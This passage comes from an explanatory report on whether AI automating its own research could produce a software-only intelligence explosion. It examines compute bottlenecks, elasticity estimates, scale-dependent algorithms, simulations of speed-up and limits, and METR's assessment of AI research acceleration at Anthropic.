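METR (2026) then measured how far agents could get in the same contest before human labour became more cost-effective. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in training speed. Agents did better than that at first but then levelled off, and people overtook them at budgets between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. At $3,000, the agents had made training only a little over 1% faster. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did not.

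That evidence is limited to one contest and to agents working without people. The Decoder notes that people and agents more commonly work together. It also notes that Opus 5, released three days after METR's results, scored 30.2% on a reasoning test where Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5%. METR did not test Opus 5, and stronger models have been released since.

Acceleration is still possible in the apple-picking model, because the apples are improvements that can make the next robot taller. Progress sustains itself if enough improvements lie just above the current robot's reach, and if finding them increases the next robot's reach by more than the previous gain. Each doubling of the time horizon then has to help produce more than one further doubling. Nobody knows how many improvements lie at each height. Tadepalli adds that the model assumes AI labour is plentiful, so even if there are enough improvements,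 only the capability condition is met.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The improvements AI can make most easily are often those it can test with little time and compute. An agent can test in minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but a new network design may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms, which may include much of coding and mathematics, from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy.

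The feedback loop only requires AI to improve at a narrow set of tasks. AI could get better at optimising algorithms, and the improved algorithms could make it better still at that work, while its ability to run a company or manage a laboratory rose much more slowly. Progress on benchmarks could then accelerate with little effect on economic growth.

A narrow acceleration might also be short. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, training still needs half the original amount. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI can also improve the other process.

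Public records show that AI's effect has been uneven even on work that is easy to check. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery up to August 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply, with those for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, going from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though METR considered that harder to measure.

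At that point METR saw no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including those for the NanoGPT contest and a chess program. These records matter because the feedback loop depends on improving algorithms. But AI companies may be keeping their own efficiency gains secret, so their progress could be accelerating without showing up in public records.

Scarce data is one reason an acceleration might stay narrow. AI has an almost unlimited supply of coding problems to practise on, with reliable marks, because a program can check whether code runs. Training in business strategy depends more on examples and judgements from people, since no program can check the answers that way. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text. If he is right, better algorithms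 alone might do little for skills where good data are hard to get.

There are two replies to the concern that training data will run short. Although filtering web text may be a one-time gain, developers can keep making new material for later stages of training, including exercises that AI could help design. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Ho and others found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

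Narrow gains could also lead to broad ones. An AI system trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either discovery would help with almost any kind of work. Seventeen of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a path from excellent coding to excellent AI research, with human oversight limiting the speed-up in between. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because agents that are good at measurable improvements may be worse at finding the breakthroughs that would extend those gains to other work.

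## Would a fixed supply of chips stop it?

The conditions for acceleration set out so far depend on the number of AI researchers and on those researchers always having enough compute to test their ideas, which may not hold if the supply of chips is fixed. This is probably the strongest objection to a software-only intelligence explosion, and it has two versions. The first is that AI research consists largely of experiments, so a company that multiplies its researchers without adding chips mostly makes them wait longer for chips. The second is that many of the best algorithms of the past decade help mainly in large training runs, so a company that can't make its runs larger may gain much less from its discoveries.

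### A ceiling on the speed of research

Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in 2024, at a cost of about $4.5 billion, though it includes basic research and the generation of artificial training data in that share. The estimate relies on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

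Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the objection before arguing against it. AI researchers could at first get more from the same chips by designing better experiments, but once the experiments were about as efficient as they could be, the number of chips would limit how fast they could make progress. Each new improvement would also take more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow down.

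Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the research labour of people and AI, and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the two inputs are interchangeable. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and more labour can raise the pace only up to a limit.

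To find the ceiling, set K and L to 1 and give them equal weights, so that Y is also 1, today's pace. Then hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

maximum Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.2, the maximum speedup is 2^5, or 32. Even with an unlimited number of AI researchers, software would progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

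Pace of progress with compute fixed, as a multiple of today's:

| Increase in research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 4 | 2 |

Progress would also slow after reaching the ceiling, because once adding labour stops helping, research effort is effectively constant while ideas keep getting harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling of software quality, so five doublings would cancel a 32-fold speed-up. By then software would be 32 times better, far short of the thousandfold gain that three years of progress requires.

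Epoch AI used this reasoning in a passage that Forethought quotes. Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI concluded that with complements this strong, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was not sure how Epoch AI got that figure, but a β of about 1 would produce it, since a sixfold speed-up disappears once software is six times better. Epoch AI also said it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research itself.

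### Is AI research like manufacturing?

According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ for other kinds of production run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Davidson expects ρ to be closer to zero for AI.

Part of the argument is that nobody has tested the formula under anything like these conditions. Economists often estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Economists also tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods. Davidson, drawing on the economist Charles Jones, suggests this may be because producers with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first but later reorganise around them. Reorganising a factory may take years, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

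The economic estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, while a software explosion would produce better ones too. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed how much faster AI would progress if all researchers were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. That is as large as the maximum gain that Epoch AI's manufacturing figure allows from adding unlimited workers.

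Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. With abundant labour, a company could shrink its experiments, stop unpromising ones early and rewrite every inefficient piece of code. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment. Davidson therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still insist on a low ceiling.

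Davidson argues that within this range the exact value hardly matters until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the table shows that at a thousandfold increase, progress is already three times slower with a ρ of −0.2 than with a ρ of 0. Davidson tentatively estimated a 10% to 40% chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware. This is a stricter test than fitting three years of progress into months.

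### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution in AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from 2023 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

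They inferred substitution from how the companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. If chips can easily do the job of researchers, a company that wants to keep costs down will buy far more compute for each employee. If it needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, its mix will barely change, and wages will take up a growing share of its budget. The equation they fitted was

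ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, equal to 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. If labour can replace compute this easily, a fixed stock of chips would put no upper limit on research.

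They then tried a version that replaces compute as the input with the number of experiments the company can run at close to the size of its leading models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. If both grow tenfold, the company has ten times the research compute but can run no more of these experiments than before.

This change reverses the answer. Models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to an employee, even as compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments wouldn't speed up progress.

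Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. The first uses better data, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The exact ratio doesn't affect σ, but it may have changed over time. Holding it constant also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, even though the second version is supposed to measure the effect of changing that number. Headcounts included staff who did no research, and many of the wage figures came from job advertisements and salary websites.

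If labour and compute are substitutes, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, as before. If they are complements, it accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

In the intermediate case, where σ is 1 and ρ is 0, there is no ceiling, but extra labour still counts for less. The threshold for *r* becomes 1 divided by labour's weight in research, which is 2 if labour and compute have equal weights and 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight. Even the most optimistic value in Davidson's preferred range for ρ therefore leaves a substantial obstacle.

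Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could easily get better evidence by asking their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. Compute already plays a large role in some informal estimates. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need compute.

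### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Chan and colleagues conclude from the available data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as leading models grow. They consider it unclear whether experiments do need proportionally more.

Forethought argues that better software allows more experiments as well as more researchers. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. The number of experiments can then grow along with the number of researchers, so a fixed supply of chips no longer sets a ceiling on progress.

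In their second version, Whitfill and Wu respond that the same algorithm also improves the company's leading model, so a test model of a given ability falls further behind it. A company that could run ten experiments at a tenth of the size of its leading model can still run only ten at that relative size after efficiency doubles. If researchers need to know what happens near the frontier, the efficiency gain doesn't let them run more of the experiments they need.

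Researchers may not need experiments that large. If they can predict the results of a full training run from tests a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but show that a constant advantage from small tests doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. To make a difference, the tests would have to keep shrinking relative to the leading models, for instance because AI became steadily better than people at predicting large-scale results from small ones.

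Forethought's best evidence that this is possible comes from the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell considerably. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did. This is strong evidence against a σ close to zero. Davidson adds that companies need only one good way around the bottleneck. For example, building better tools around existing models may require few large experiments.

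The historical argument, however, assumes that researchers' discoveries drove the steady progress of the past decade. Some of the progress credited to those discoveries may have come from larger training runs instead.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Earlier work estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace this gain to particular inventions.

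They started with a small transformer and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and the method of representing word order. Most of the modern versions improved efficiency less than twofold. Together with the move to the transformer itself, they improved it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for inventions the team did not test, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which was still almost 300 times too small.

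Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared designs at different scales. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023 gave a 352-fold gap between LSTMs and early transformers.

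A better balance between model size and training data contributed a 3.7-fold gain, and it also helps more at larger scales. The remaining inventions contributed 2.6-fold. Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and the better balance. For a developer with a very small compute budget, the total gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

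A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep the efficiency it already had but lose the growth in efficiency that comes from using existing inventions at ever larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. If developers add this technique to transformers and train them with more compute every year, without inventing anything new, efficiency appears to rise 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the gain is always twofold, so the growth rate is zero.

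The same finding is a problem for Davidson's hope of learning from smaller experiments. A method that works well at scale may look only modestly useful, or even harmful, in a small test, so researchers with limited compute could discard an idea as important as the transformer.

These results rest on a long extrapolation. The 2023 training run used over a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fitted trend, so a small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the total a lot. Researchers might also have found better settings for large LSTMs if they had kept working on them. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have contributed much of the progress since.

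### Would research adapt to fixed compute?

In the usual formula for effective compute, efficiency (A) times training compute (T), better algorithms can always make up for fewer chips. To show how badly this could fail, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the capability of the model, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose both start at 10, so that C is 100. If AI researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, the usual formula gives a hundredfold gain in C. In the alternative formula, C stays at 100 because there isn't enough compute to use the new algorithms. If T then doubles to 20, C rises to 400. With chips fixed, C can't exceed T² in this formula.

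Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the future could differ from the past. Perhaps researchers discovered methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than anyone would have, and they couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, they would have an incentive to look for methods that get more out of a training run of fixed size. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change.

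University laboratories and entrants in the NanoGPT contest already have to use small training runs. But slow progress at small scales is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that there was little to find or that most of the talent and money went elsewhere. The reply shows that a software-only explosion is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, but it gives no evidence that small-scale methods would improve fast enough.

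Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms count against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. Its size depends on how people measure progress. A comparison with an LSTM from 2012 includes all the benefit of a decade's growth in compute. A comparison between a company's latest methods and those from a few months earlier includes very little, because the company's training runs have hardly grown in between. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress over these shorter periods.

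If so, their internal figures would be a fairly good guide to progress with a fixed supply of chips. Outsiders don't have those figures, and many published estimates, including the one Gundlach and colleagues examined, cover long periods in which compute grew enormously. Estimates of *r* based on those periods may therefore still be too high. Davidson wants the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

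### What the rates of progress measure

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because they count different things. The table applies three of these estimates to the thousandfold gain in effective compute that three years of progress requires.

| What the estimate counts | Gain per year | Years to gain 1,000-fold on fixed chips | Speed-up needed to do it in six months |
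|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to predict text equally well, first stage of training only | 3-fold | 6.3 | 13 times |
| Compute needed for the same combined score on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 3.9 | 8 times |
| Compute needed for the same capability, with all stages of development included | 10-fold | 3.0 | 6 times |

The lowest figure, from 2024 work by Anson Ho and others, is the rate behind the 22,000-fold estimate. The middle one is from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. The highest is a 2026 estimate by Ho. Cunningham and colleagues cite it along with a 3.5-fold estimate that also covers all stages of development, so a difference in scope can't explain the whole range. The recent figures are also less certain because outsiders know little about how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024.

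The higher rates include some gains that would be smaller on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved ability as much as a tenfold increase in compute for the first stage of training. But these models need substantially more compute to run, so a company with a fixed amount of inference compute could run fewer of them, which would partly offset the gain in ability.

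Whether the earlier ceilings allow these speed-ups depends heavily on ρ. A ceiling of 4 is too low at any of these rates. The manufacturing figure of about 6 is just too low at the fastest rate, even before ideas get harder to find. A ceiling of 32 is high enough at every rate, unless the increasing difficulty of research uses up the extra room first. The higher rates also raise the target above a thousandfold, because that figure assumes effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, and at the higher rates it would have been growing faster.

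### Strong models without record training runs

In December 2026 Anthropic released some of the data that outsiders had been missing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a record of how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan also stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some used far less compute than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes. A reply there points out that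 the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4o, released in 2024. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4o, and perhaps less than twice as much, yet they are far more capable. This is hard to reconcile with the extreme formula, in which capability stops rising unless training compute grows, though the comparison doesn't measure algorithmic progress because the two companies' methods differ. McCandlish credits much of the recent gain to better algorithms, and thinks progress could continue to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

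Kaplan's figures don't provide comparable evidence about experiments, because Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing rapidly. OpenAI's compute spending also grew rapidly. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the company committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

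When research compute grows and final training runs don't, a company can run more near-frontier experiments, which would reverse the decade-long decline that Davidson's historical argument relies on. The recent gains are therefore compatible with Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, in which researchers can make progress only by running more of these experiments. They are also compatible with the optimistic version, because AI was taking over more of the research at the same time. To test which version is right, a company would have to hold its experiment and inference compute steady while its AI research labour grew, but the leading developers have been doing the opposite.

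## How fast could it go, and where would it end?

If a fixed supply of chips doesn't stop the loop, the size of the result depends on how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research, whether that progress then speeds up or slows down, and how much room software has left to improve. Davidson and Houlden gave each of these factors a range and ran simulations with values drawn at random. They found about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

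### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden start from a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Its compute stays constant, and its staff never pause the work to check that it is safe or legal.

Software progress would speed up by much less than 900 times, because research also needs experiments. If labour and compute count equally, making every researcher 30 times faster multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. With a λ of 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The two effects together make progress about 15 times as fast.

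Other methods gave widely varying estimates. Five AI researchers' direct guesses implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress, but their guesses about each source of the speed-up implied 28-fold. The forecasting scenario AI 2027 gave 5-fold for AI that matches the best human programmers and 417-fold for AI that matches the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold, because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

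### How far is software from its limits?

The human brain uses an estimated 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company would need 10^28 to train the first AI that can do all AI research. Training would then have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning, though they allow for anything from 100 to 1 million times. If training such an AI took only 10^26 operations, the limit Kaplan gave for most Claude models released in 2026, a 100-fold improvement would be enough.

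Human learning is not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list several ways to improve on it:

| Source of further gains | Estimated improvement in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a human lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
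| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies, without language | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item comes from comparing the brain with a language model. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data, if it processes one a second for 30 years. Developers of language models usually aim for about 20 pieces of data per parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on much more data could perform as well using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But the brain may follow a completely different rule.

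Multiplying all the items gives a gain of 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning raises the range to 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so that leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

They call this estimate massively uncertain, and it goes far beyond anything in the historical record. Epoch AI found that training efficiency for GPT-2-level models improved 100-fold in three years, and had no examples of much larger gains.

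### What the 60% and 20% depend on

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. If compute stays fixed, all progress has to come from software, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. An initial sixfold speed-up is enough if that pace holds for the year. Making ten years of progress in one year requires a 20-fold speed-up.

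Their range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. The full simulations gave 57% and 18%. This suggests that the headline results come mostly from the guess about the initial jump, with later acceleration in some simulations roughly offsetting later slowdowns in others. The 60% figure is therefore not the chance of self-sustaining acceleration, since progress could slow down from the first day and still fit three years of progress into one. Davidson and Houlden happen to put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at about 60% too.

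Acceleration matters much more over shorter periods. The simulations gave a 41% chance of three years of progress in four months and a 12% chance of ten years of progress in the same time. Without acceleration, the first result would require an initial jump of at least 18-fold, which has only a 21% chance, and the second would require a 60-fold jump, which is outside the range.

How long acceleration lasts depends on how *r* changes. In the simulations, *r* falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero when software hits its limit. With the median values, *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, after roughly two factors of ten of improvement. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could fall much sooner, or not until software is close to its limits.

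The initial speed-up also depends on how well research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume no ceiling. Manufacturing data imply a ceiling of about 6, which would narrowly rule out fitting three years of progress into one.

They also assume that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in the past, which may be optimistic if good training data become harder to produce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, gives two reasons to expect this difficulty. Developers can now get good data from human experts, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build example financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce examples that surpass theirs, which takes more thought and more compute. AI also learned existing research methods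 from millions of human-written explanations and programs, which would not exist for new methods.

Davidson expects both problems to slow an explosion without ending the acceleration. Even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. But he accepts that if better data become much harder to make, forecasts, including his own, have been too aggressive. Data in many areas are already close to the level of human experts, and progress there has plausibly not slowed, which is one reason to doubt that the effect is large.

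### Can growth reach infinity?

When *r* stays above 1, the standard equation predicts infinitely good software at a finite date. In the earlier example, where progress became ten times as fast after 17 months, the doubling times add up to no more than about 19 months, however many doublings there are.

Ord argues that this result comes from treating improvement as continuous. But a better AI system can contribute to research only after it is built, so progress comes in steps, each taking one generation time.

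The table compares two series that both start with a capability of 2. In the first, each generation takes 12 months and squares the capability of the previous one. In the second, each generation adds 1 to the capability and takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | Fixed interval: month completed | Capability | Shrinking interval: month completed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 4 | 24 | 3 |
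| Second | 24 | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 36 | 256 | 42 | 5 |
| Fourth | 48 | 65,536 | 45 | 6 |
| Fifth | 60 | 4.3 billion | 46.5 | 7 |

The series with the fixed interval grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. In the other series, the intervals keep halving, from 24 months to 12, 6, 3 and so on, so together they never exceed 48 months. Infinitely many generations would finish by then, so capability would pass every finite number, even though each generation adds little.

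The intervals in this series match a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs that do research work on faster chips and then run on them. Each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the one before.

For growth to reach infinity at a finite date, the interval between generations also has to shrink quickly enough. If the *n*th generation takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the first thousand generations take about seven and a half years. The total time grows without limit as more generations follow, so in this case growth never reaches infinity at a finite date.

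Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the interval between generations indefinitely. In Solomonoff's example, the thirtieth generation would take about a tenth of a second. The normal outcome in Ord's analysis is therefore growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time, which the standard equation does not allow. Rising growth rates alone would not show that AI was heading for infinity.

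### Training runs and the interval between generations

Training a leading model takes three months or more. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach about nine months around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

This limit assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improved ten times as fast and chips did not improve, the same reasoning would give a limit of about one month. Faster progress would therefore give companies a strong reason to shorten their runs.

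Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. When a new method halves the compute needed for training, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this tradeoff to estimate how much retraining would slow acceleration. Its central assumption is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Shortening training runs to match that pace takes one more doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but still happens.

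The delay is much larger if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought simulated an explosion that starts with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Under one set of assumptions, capability became infinite in 5 months without retraining, 10 months with retraining and an initial run of 30 days, and 16 months with retraining and an initial run of 100 days. The infinite endpoint is unrealistic for the reasons Ord gives, but the comparison still shows how much long training runs could delay an explosion. Forethought concludes that with three-month runs, an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months.

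Companies can also improve a model without training a new one, for example by fine-tuning it, and the simulation leaves out most of these gains. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such improvements, or shorter training runs, can go. Ord is doubtful about the fastest loops, in which an AI agent might take only seconds to rewrite the program that manages its work. He thinks the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

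### How many researchers can work at once?

Some research steps have to wait for others. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten an experiment in which each calculation needs the result of the last. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that economists' standard equation ignores this limit. With a λ of 0.6, the equation predicts that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 63 times as fast, and a million times as many, about 4,000 times as fast.

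Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of trying to double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, can raise the maximum pace by letting engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology" and argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once.

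The outcome of full automation then depends on how quickly these methods improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an *r* above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

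AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records immediately, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. More intelligent researchers could also speed up progress even if their number stayed the same.

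Hardly anyone has studied how large these effects are. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as the NanoGPT contest, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

### Where growth would level off

Ord describes a plausible course for an explosion that runs into these limits. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, the generation time shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, until capability levels off near a ceiling.

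That ceiling could be far below the greatest possible intelligence. Neural networks may be much less efficient than the best possible design, and AI may lack data on skills that people can't easily put into words. Even unlimited effective compute might not produce good judgement in fields where no program can check the answers. Some measures of AI could also reach infinity without AI becoming generally superhuman. For example, an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean only that a model completes that kind of task with perfect reliability.

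Growth could still continue well beyond today's level before reaching such a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of the effect of a millionfold rise in effective compute, or about six years of progress. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems as capable as top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, could end up with 30 million much more capable systems thinking 120 times as fast as people.

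An explosion doesn't require an unusual growth curve either. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

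## What have measurements inside AI companies shown?

Estimates of the initial speed-up from full automation are guesses, but AI already does enough research for outsiders to look for a smaller speed-up. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR used unpublished company data to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the pace has probably about doubled and that AI is responsible for most of the increase. A doubling falls short of an intelligence explosion, and Anthropic's supply of compute was growing the whole time.

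### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, but METR did not try them itself.

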